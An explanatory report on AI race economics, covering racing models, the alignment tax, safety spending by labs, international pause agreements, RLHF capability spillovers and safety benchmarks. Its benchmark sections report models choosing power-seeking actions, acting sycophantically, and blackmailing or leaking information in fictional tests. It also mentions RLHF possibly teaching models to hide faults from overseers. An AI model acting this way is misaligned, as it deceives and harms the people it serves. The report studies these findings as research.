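The 18 months is an assumption. Gan chooses the value of arriving early so that the labs put half their compute into capability research, as the scenario requires. The model does show that impatience and shared hazard can't explain such a fast race by themselves, so the contest between the labs must account for the rest.

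The 69-month figure also needs careful interpretation, because the common rule almost stops capability research while compute grows about 2,900-fold, and it is hard to see who would pay for that. The last row is closer to something a government might attempt, but it removes much less risk.

How much of the difference the contest explains also depends on the level of danger. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest's share of the difference falls from 65 to 44 percent, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed. Making labs bear more of the harm they cause would then matter at least as much as weakening the contest.

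### More safety research without a speed limit

Gan then requires all three labs to put 25 percent of their compute into safety research instead of 5. If they kept capability research at 50 percent, the risk in the model would be about 46 percent. But safer development makes speed less dangerous, so the labs raise capability research to 75 percent, leaving no compute to serve customers. The risk falls from 75 percent to only 53.6 percent. The extra capability research cancels about a quarter of the safety gain, which is partial risk compensation.

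More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research yields 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Across the higher yields that Gan tries, this speedup cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

With the same 25 percent safety share, a common rule on speed lowers the risk to 4.1 percent. The rule accounts for nearly all of that reduction, since it already lowers the risk to 5.8 percent with the usual safety share. A fairer comparison for the extra safety research is the rule that allows at most a year of delay, which leaves a risk of 47 percent. The extra research reduces the risk by about three quarters as much as this one-year slowdown, which is a substantial benefit for a measure that does not limit speed.

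In the model, labs get no income from customers before the takeoff period ends, so they lose nothing by moving customers' compute into research. The exact figures depend on this odd feature, and a lab that needed the income would probably speed up less.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. They will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies advance.

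Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from arriving early. The audits could lower risk by increasing safety work, but the labs' response would offset part of that reduction. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change this. A voluntary promise to go slowly wouldn't hold in the model either. If one lab cut its capability research to 0.06 percent, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would be 57 percent.

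Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves more room for a voluntary agreement than Gan's does. Their firms watch each other and can return to racing if a rival cheats, while Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period and can't respond. Where both racing and pacing are possible, regular meetings might persuade the firms that the others will pace, and auditors might expose cheating early. But the accord contains no agreed pace to monitor, and it doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

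Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry's frontier. The contest and the hazard externality would both disappear, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publication also helps foreign rivals, which are not in the model.

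### More rivals and unequal rivals

The number of competitors matters both in Gan's model and in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), but for different reasons. In the main version of Gan's model, every lab brings its own compute. The risk is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, because each lab has more rivals to beat and takes a smaller share of the danger into account.

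Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, which each split their share between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but whether they raise or lower its risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Policies that can help in some cases include mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public developer.

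The distance between rivals can matter as much as their number. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. They learn at uncertain speeds, so a state that is behind may catch up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one has little chance, the weaker state uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous under those conditions.

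The result reverses when hostility is strong and the second-placed state is capable. While it is behind, that state can win only by taking risks, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe add that this may lead the front-runner to take greater risks too. The second-placed state becomes less reckless if it draws level. Helping a rival catch up could therefore reduce danger in one race and increase it in another.

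*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports some experimental evidence of this behaviour in people. Participants who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and those who were ahead chose it less. Participants were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had. These results were exploratory, found after the data failed to support the researchers' original hypotheses, so they need repeating.

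### Time for safety research

Racing leaves less time for safety research even if it never leads developers to take reckless shortcuts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is available for safety research for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it. Developers therefore reach any given level of capability with less accumulated safety knowledge.

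In Gan's takeoff model, 36 months of ordinary safety research reduces later hazard by a factor of 22, but 18 months reduces it by a factor of only 4.7. Halving the research time therefore makes later hazard more than four times as high.

Supporters of racing reply that alignment research requires advanced models. Suppose that safety advanced only when capability did, and by half as much. Firms that stopped at the threshold to let safety catch up would wait forever, because safety would stop too. Pacing works only to the extent that researchers can still learn from the models they already have.

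Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much of what makes AI safe isn't technical. Legislation and agreements between governments take time, and better models can speed them up only so much. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangers, which are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a test finds one.

### Whether a lead can pay for safety

A stronger reply is that racing now can create time for safety research later. A developer far enough ahead can stop near the dangerous level, use its lead for that research and still finish first. Currie finds formally that a leading team with a large enough advantage can choose the level of safety that is best for society and still win.

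Suppose the dangerous level is four years away at normal speed and two years away at double speed. A lab that races while its rival keeps to normal speed gets there two years before the rival. If it spends all of that lead on safety, it will have had four years of safety research, the same as if it had never raced, and it will have done the last two with much better models. In this case, the argument that racing leaves less time for safety research fails, and racing might even be safer.

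But if the rival also doubles its speed, neither lab has a lead and both have only two years. Even with a lead, the racing lab spends its spare years holding a nearly dangerous system, while a slower lab would have spent much of that time with weaker ones. The case for building a lead is therefore strongest when rivals can't speed up, late safety research is much more productive than early research, and the lab can keep its most capable system secure while it waits.

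Some who favour racing doubt that anything but a lead can provide time for safety research. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes Aschenbrenner's 2024 remark that hopes for an international safety treaty seem "fanciful". If he is right, a lead may be the only source of delay, but leads are hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that well-funded states could steal a model, that catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, and that a rival facing defeat might sabotage or bomb data centres.

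The leader must also be willing to give up its lead. In Gan's contest, a lab that gives up a one-year lead lowers its chance of winning from 55 percent to one third. Fudenberg and Koh work through a similar choice for a firm with a small lead at the safety threshold. If the rival will keep racing after it catches up, waiting for it is worth 0.3396 and racing is worth 0.3448, measured against current profit, so the leader keeps racing. If both firms would pace once they were level, the same leader slows down. The leader is therefore more likely to use its lead for safety when it already expects cooperation, which is also when it had the least need to race for the lead.

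Fear of catastrophe may not change the leader's mind either. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who each expect the other to deploy if they hold back. Suppose that deployment is safe with probability 0.5 and the prize is worth 6. Deploying reduces a player's payoff by 1, and a catastrophe reduces each player's payoff by 10. Deploying first then has an expected value of −3, and letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −5. Each player prefers to deploy first, however bad the catastrophe, because it would face the same risk of the same loss if its rival deployed. In Fudenberg and Koh's result, by contrast, greater danger favours pacing because a firm that waits can lead its rival to wait as well.

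Fear of a catastrophe can speed up the race. If a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, and a catastrophe would do 10 units of harm, it expects to prevent 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of harm by going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. Two labs that each think they are the more careful one would both have this extra reason to race, although at most one of them can be right.

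## Who pays for research that lowers everyone's tax

A lab that discovers a cheaper way to make AI safe can publish the method or keep it secret. If it publishes, its rivals' alignment tax falls too, even though they did not fund the research. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be prevented from using it. Published safety research comes close to meeting both conditions, because any lab can read the paper and the method works equally well however many labs use it.

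Suppose a research project costs 10 and would save each of three labs 6. Together they would save 18, a gain of 8 after paying for the project. But a lab that pays alone spends 10 to save 6 and loses 4, so none of them starts. Splitting the cost equally would leave each lab 2.67 better off. But if two labs agree to pay 5 each, they still gain 1 each and the third gains 6 without paying, so each lab would rather let the other two pay. An outside funder could start the project by offering one lab slightly more than 4, on condition that it publishes the result.

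A race changes these figures in two ways. A saving that rivals also receive gives no lab a lead, so a lab may value it at less than 6. But a catastrophe at one lab would hurt all of them, so each lab gains when its rivals become safer. If a lab valued each rival's improvement at 2, the project would be worth 10 to it, and it would break even if it paid for the project alone.

The second effect could be large. In Gan's scenario, three labs racing at full speed run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and each contributes a third of the hazard. A method that halved the hazard of any lab using it would lower the risk to about 69 percent if one lab kept it secret, and to 50 percent if all three used it. This assumes that no lab speeds up in response.

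A lab has more reason to pay for a method it can keep secret. The lab saves 6 and may win business from rivals whose costs haven't fallen. If that business is worth 5, the project returns 11 for a cost of 10, so the lab goes ahead. But the other two labs stay as dangerous as before.

The owner could also sell the method. At a price of 5, each rival would gain 1, and the owner would make a profit of 6 even if it won no business from them. But buyers want to see that a safety method works before they pay, and once they have seen it, they may be able to copy it.

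### Who gains when a lab shares its methods

A follower saves the most, because it skips the research and gets a tested method. The leader gives up part of its advantage, but it also gains from making the follower's systems safer if those systems could endanger it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates this gain for two countries. The follower starts six months behind and builds safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. In one version of the model, the danger continues until both countries have completed the takeoff period. If the leader slows down and puts 25 percent of its compute into safety, the risk of a catastrophe in either country is still 90 percent. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk is 35 percent. When both countries race at full speed, the same sharing lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, partly because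 the leader has had less time to make safety progress to share.

The world gains most from a new safety method if the least careful developer adopts it. If three developers' systems carry risks of 2, 5 and 20 percent, halving the largest risk removes ten percentage points, while halving the smallest removes only one. But the least careful developer also accepts the smallest tax. If the method lowers the tax from 30 to 8 percent and that developer would accept only 5, it still won't adopt the method after publication. Similarly, FAR.AI's tests found that some leading models remained vulnerable to attacks with publicly known defences.

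*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more hopeful about states. It suggests that if one state finds ways to handle the alignment problem and shares them, other states will probably adopt them. This is a helpful counterpart to the unilateralist's curse, in which several states can each take a dangerous step alone and the least cautious one can endanger everyone. Sharing would also signal that the state wants to avoid a race. As a precedent, the paper cites the sharing with the Soviet Union of permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

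States won't share everything, though. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concludes that a state could share techniques that reliably reduce the risk of an AI copying and improving itself without human approval, if sharing them lowers global risk and reveals no sensitive commercial or security information.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leading state shares technology and the lagging state stops competing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

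In the model, two states build up AI knowledge through research. The first to reach an unknown threshold discovers transformative AI and wins the race. Research also risks failures that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. The leader keeps only the final discovery to itself. If either state breaks the deal, both abandon it permanently and go back to competing.

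The leader is then certain to win, and the laggard gets useful technology without doing the research. Both can also expect fewer failures than in a race, because only the leader does research and the laggard uses designs that the leader has already tested.

When the prize is large and ordinary advances are fairly valuable, both states may accept the bargain only if the gap between them is moderate, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, both accept if the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race because it will probably win anyway. If defeat is only a quarter as bad, the states don't agree at any gap, because the leader has less to fear from a race.

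Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. As the laggard falls further behind, the leader has less reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. Some of these bargains hold even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research.

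Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose final text the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The evidence on this trade is mixed. Some studies found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

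The laggard has to concede more in the AI version, because it must let its rival reach transformative AI first. A great power might never agree to that. The model also leaves out spending on safety, so it shows how a leader could bargain for a laggard's restraint but not who would fund safety research. Stafford and Trager do expect a laggard's withdrawal to reduce the pressure to cut corners.

### Why helping the careful lab can backfire

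A government could instead subsidise compute for the labs it trusts. Jensen and colleagues study this with the model described earlier, in which labs divide compute between performance and safety. When any lab can cause a disaster, a lab's expected payoff is

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ).

Here q is the lab's chance of winning, which equals its share of the labs' total performance, σ is the chance that no lab causes a disaster, d is the lab's loss from a disaster, and r is the price of compute. A subsidy lowers r for the lab that receives it.

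If two identical labs pay the same price for compute, raising that price makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. In that case, safety gets harder so quickly as performance rises that labs become safer when they buy less compute. This matters for Jones's question about taxing AI chips to fund safety research, because if θ is below α/β, the higher price by itself makes labs less safe, and the research would have to make up for that.

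Subsidizing a careful lab's compute may also lead a less careful rival to cut safety to keep up. Suppose the subsidy lowers the careful lab's risk of causing a disaster from 5 to 4 percent, but the rival's cuts raise its risk from 20 to 25 percent. If both labs can cause a disaster, the total risk rises from 24 to 28 percent. If only the lab that wins the race can, and the subsidy raises the careful lab's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, the total risk barely falls, from 12.5 to 12.4 percent.

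Subsidising the less careful lab can work better. An advantage gives that lab less need to cut corners, and the careful lab won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues find that this is the better choice under many assumptions when the careful lab would lose more from a disaster than its rival would.

The analysis also covers a lab that is careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is almost effortless, subsidising the careful lab is better. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising the rival may be better. These results apply to labs that want to win and that value safety because they would lose the prize or more in a disaster. A lab that cared only about safety would behave differently.

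Part of the problem is that a lab can spend cheap compute on performance. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a short summary of the research, Jensen says conditional subsidies, such as a discount for labs that pass a safety audit, are probably much better. A grant for published safety research, as in the three-lab example, also lowers every lab's tax without favouring one of them.

### What labs have promised and spent

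In 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control superintelligent AI. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this compute, only a far smaller amount through the ordinary budget. Quartz, relaying Fortune's reporting, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned.

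According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI has since described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, which would let the company count other teams' work toward the pledge.

The promise was also hard to check. One of Fortune's sources said it was unclear whether OpenAI meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. Because the pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, its share of OpenAI's total compute would have shrunk as that total grew. If a lab sets aside 20 percent of its present compute and its total doubles every year, the same amount is 2.5 percent of the total after three years.

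Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked for much more in a 2024 article in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

The available figures are far below a third. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. One week may be untypical, but few labs have published anything comparable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says it will let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would make a future pledge easier to check than OpenAI's was.

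Staff numbers show a similar pattern. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. The firm estimated that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic, with an estimated 119 safety staff, said that safety work is part of all its key teams.

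If safety research has diminishing returns, more money would help less than proportionally. In Gan's takeoff model, capability and safety research together use 55 percent of a lab's compute. Raising safety research from its usual 5 percent of the lab's compute to a third of that combined share, or about 18 percent, would more than triple its compute but speed up learning by only 46 percent.

Spending figures also don't show how much of the research other labs can use. A lab could spend a third of its budget on protecting its own products without lowering its rivals' tax.

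### Agreements while compute keeps growing

Countries face the same problem as labs, and no government above them can make them all pay. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause capability research while continuing safety research.

If the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader raises the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late, when systems are very dangerous and the follower can catch up. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers the risk to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. The larger benefit of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. The follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent.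 The 7 percent figure holds only if the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period. If the danger continues until both have finished, the risk is 79 percent.

At the start of a pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up, although it is only six months behind. Most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. But both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a cheating follower could catch up in under six months, even though neither country's AI has advanced.

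Each country has to decide whether to cheat. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to a country, an open race is worth 1.0, and cheating is worth 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time. A cheat that gets caught in time falls back to 1.0. If q is the chance of being caught, cheating doesn't pay when

3.2 − 2.2q ≤ 2.5,

so q must be at least 32 percent. As the time to catch up gets shorter, inspectors must work more intensively to keep the same chance of finding a cheat in time. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for this, because that is all it gains from the agreement.

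| Months into the pause | Time a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 in month 18.9, and after that the countries would rather race. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. A 32 percent chance of being caught cheating is also a weak safeguard against a government that misjudges its interests.

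Safety research can make the agreement last longer. Suppose the agreement commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors check this too. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, matching the research cuts the remaining risk by about a third. In the example, the same proportional cut raises the value of keeping the agreement from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends the agreement to month 25.5. The matching requirement also deals with part of the public-good problem, because a country must do its share of the research to keep the agreement's benefits.

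Agreements are harder between near equals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original monitoring cost the agreement never starts. Stafford and Trager also find that a small gap can prevent a deal, but in their model this is because the follower has too good a chance of winning.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that a country loses its strategic position as soon as a cheat overtakes it. In the simulation, though, the leader would resume work and still finish first. With the takeoff scenario's risks in place of the example's, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader wouldn't restart development even if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to do so doesn't deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the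 agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once.

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. By Gan's test, a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring than in the example, or a limit on how fast both countries add compute.

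## Safety research that also advances capability

This report has so far assumed that safety research adds only to safety knowledge and capability research only to capability, but some projects add to both. The capability gain from a safety project is called a capability spillover, and a large spillover can cancel the good the project does.

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people compare a language model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that are harmless as well as helpful, the language model learns to refuse dangerous requests and also gets better at following ordinary instructions, which makes it a better product.

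### When a mixed project helps

Whether such a project helps depends on how fast required safety rises with capability. Suppose a project adds 4 percent to safety knowledge and 3 percent to capability. If required safety grows in step with capability, the field needs 3 percent more safety knowledge and gets 4, so the project helps. If required safety grows 1.5 times as fast as capability, the field needs about 4.5 percent more but still gets only 4, so the project does harm. The two effects cancel when required safety grows about 1.33 times as fast as capability.

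The harm is easy to miss because the project makes every existing system easier to align. When required safety grows 1.5 times as fast as capability, the project raises the highest capability that developers know how to make safe by 2.6 percent, but it raises frontier capability by 3 percent.

This calculation counts the whole capability gain as an effect of the project. If another lab would have made the same advance six months later, the project only brought the gain forward by six months. But it also only brought the safety gain forward by six months if the other lab's method would have been just as safe.

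### The dispute over human feedback

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021. He thinks it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has put the basic solutions into practice. Some proposals for supervising more capable systems also build directly on RLHF. One example is debate, in which AIs argue and a person judges.

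Paul Christiano thinks research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did little to speed up AI capabilities. He argues that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that commercial labs would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. He adds that safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

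Christiano wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* two months after ChatGPT came out. In the discussion under it, one reader thought that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF. The reader doubted that someone else would soon have done the same, since the only other lab with its own RLHF training by then was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, because OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

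The two disagreed less once they gave numerical estimates. The reader guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The reader estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the release had set Microsoft and Google racing each other, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

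Neither side had good evidence about RLHF itself. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, on written examples and highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano said comparisons showed a real but modest improvement, though OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The reader also pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF isn't commercially viable. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was a guess, and another participant thought the company had simply trained Sydney badly.

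Another reader argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capability if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is fair, but the capability gains came sooner too, so the early start helped only if it improved safety more than the time lost to faster capability progress would have.

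In Gan's takeoff scenario, a month of ordinary safety research cuts later hazard by about 8 percent, so a method that brings everything forward by a month must cut later hazard by about as much to break even. By this rough measure, Christiano's few days would require a cut of about 1 percent, and half of the reader's 16 weeks would require about 15 percent. These thresholds are probably too high for RLHF, because far fewer people worked on safety in those years, so losing a month meant losing less safety research. RLHF could therefore have been worthwhile even on a pessimistic view of its spillover, but nobody has measured how much hazard it removed.

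Some critics think RLHF removed very little risk, because it teaches a model to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad, which may hide faults they can't recognise. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it makes realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers easier to produce. If the critics are right, part of the 4 percent in the earlier example would not be real, and the project would do harm even where required safety grows in step with capability.

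### When the safer system is the better product

RLHF is also the main example for people who think the alignment tax can be negative. An online essay making this case cites GPT-4, which is more useful and better aligned than the base model OpenAI built it from. Leading labs adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete, without any law or agreement requiring it. If researchers found a method that made AI safe and was just as necessary for competing, commercial pressure would spread it too.

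One objection is that GPT-4 should be compared with the best unsafe model its developer could have built, rather than with its base model. Suppose that a base model scores 60 for usefulness and RLHF raises the score to 90. If the developer had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm, the score might have been 94. The aligned model is 50 percent more useful than the base model but about 4 percent less useful than the unsafe one. A lab that considers skipping safety is choosing between the aligned model and the unsafe one, so the tax is still positive.

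A method can also improve products without making safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. Suppose that a safe superintelligence is ten years away and an unsafe one is six. A method that takes two years off both would look like a negative tax to any company that sells AI, but the unsafe system would still arrive four years before the safe one, and everyone would have less time to prepare. Supporters of negative taxes accept this. They hope for methods whose safety benefit is inseparable from the capability gain, such as building AI systems that by design take other people's interests into account, but no such method exists yet.

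A truly negative tax would remove the reason to skip safety, because a lab that left out the method would have a worse product. But labs would still have a reason to race, because the first to reach a given capability would still win customers and a strategic advantage. The method might even speed up the race by bringing in more revenue.

Suppose labs release a new generation every year, and each carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. A method with a negative tax cuts this risk to 4 percent, and the extra revenue lets labs release a generation every eight months. The risk over two years rises from about 10 percent to 11.5 percent because labs release three generations instead of two. Over three generations, however, the risk falls from 14 percent to 11.5 percent. The method makes each generation safer but also brings it sooner, leaving less time to study any danger the method doesn't address.

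### Whether safety scores rise with capability

Racing would be less worrying if more capable models were automatically safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far this held on the benchmarks researchers then used to measure safety. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, choosing the combination that best separated the models. For chat models, this score captured about 71 percent of the variation in results. They then checked whether models with high capability scores also did well on each safety benchmark.

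The table gives some of the correlations. A value of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
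| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first four behave much like capability tests. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Results on the last two suggest that more capable models behaved worse in some ways. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it acts, and the two need not improve together. Ren and colleagues advise measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability, because they found it hard to predict.

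Those models are now old, but later studies also find that the answer depends on what a benchmark measures. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. Models' accuracy across all records correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a broad knowledge test, but the share of safe records they correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. A developer could therefore report that safety on R-Judge does or doesn't rise with capability, depending on the measure it chose.

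Wang and colleagues also placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Models that knew more tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44), although they were better at customer-service tasks. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. In *ELBench* (2026), a set of tests for models used in education, the correlation between safety and general capability was −0.35.

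The *ELBench* figure deserves little weight because it covers only nine models, and a correlation that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found an apparent strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared across 18 models (0.02).

It is also unclear whether the benchmarks measure what their names suggest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. This score is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

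None of these correlations shows what causes what, since the labs with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. But they give little support to the idea that making a model more capable also makes it safer. They also mean that a rising safety score is weak evidence that safety research is keeping up with capability, unless someone has checked that a more capable model wouldn't have gotten the same score without that research.

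### Why spillovers make fixed rules costly

Spillovers also matter to a regulator who wants to fix how labs divide their compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan supposes that the regulator must choose constant shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. For each of 13 sets of assumptions about that research, Gan compares the risk under those shares with the risk under the best constant shares for a regulator who knew in advance which set was true.

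In the ten cases without spillovers, the regulator loses almost nothing by not knowing how productive safety research will be. The fixed rule is never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the informed choice, even if safety research is only a quarter as productive as expected. This is because the productivity of safety research doesn't affect how fast capability advances or how much service customers lose. The regulator therefore knows from the start which rules are feasible, and much the same rule is best in every case.

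Gan models a spillover by assuming that each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as 0.2 units of capability compute. If safety research's share of total compute rises from 5 to 14.5 percent, with the extra compute taken from customers, Gan's formula implies that capability research runs about 1.8 percent faster and the lab completes the 18-month takeoff period about six days early.

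Those six days hardly change the risk of catastrophe, which is 58.7 percent with the spillover and 58.1 percent without it. But customers get the finished system sooner, along with the compute that capability research no longer needs, so they lose less service than the regulator was willing to allow. A regulator who had known about the spillover would have used the difference for more safety research, lowering the risk to 53.2 percent. The risk is therefore 5.4 percentage points higher under the fixed rule.

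In the worst of the 13 cases, the loss is 5.9 points. Learning beforehand whether spillovers exist would eliminate this loss, while learning whether safety research is weak wouldn't reduce it. A regulator who can fund only one of these studies should therefore measure spillovers, at least if Gan's figure of 0.2 is roughly right and the rule has to stay constant.

### Whether better capability pays for more safety

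Gan's result supports a more general defence of mixed projects, that better capability can let a developer give up more performance for safety. Suppose two labs sell models that score 100, and customers will accept a model up to 5 percent worse than the best one available. Each lab can give up 5 points for safety. If one finds a method that makes its model safer and also raises its score to 110, it can give up 15 points and keep its customers.

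Gan's lab has no active rival, though, and its regulator ensures that the slack goes to safety. A lab in a race may prefer to keep its model at 110 and take its rival's customers. The slack also depends on the rival not having the method. If the lab publishes the method and both models reach 110, customers will expect at least 104.5, and each lab can again give up only about 5 points.

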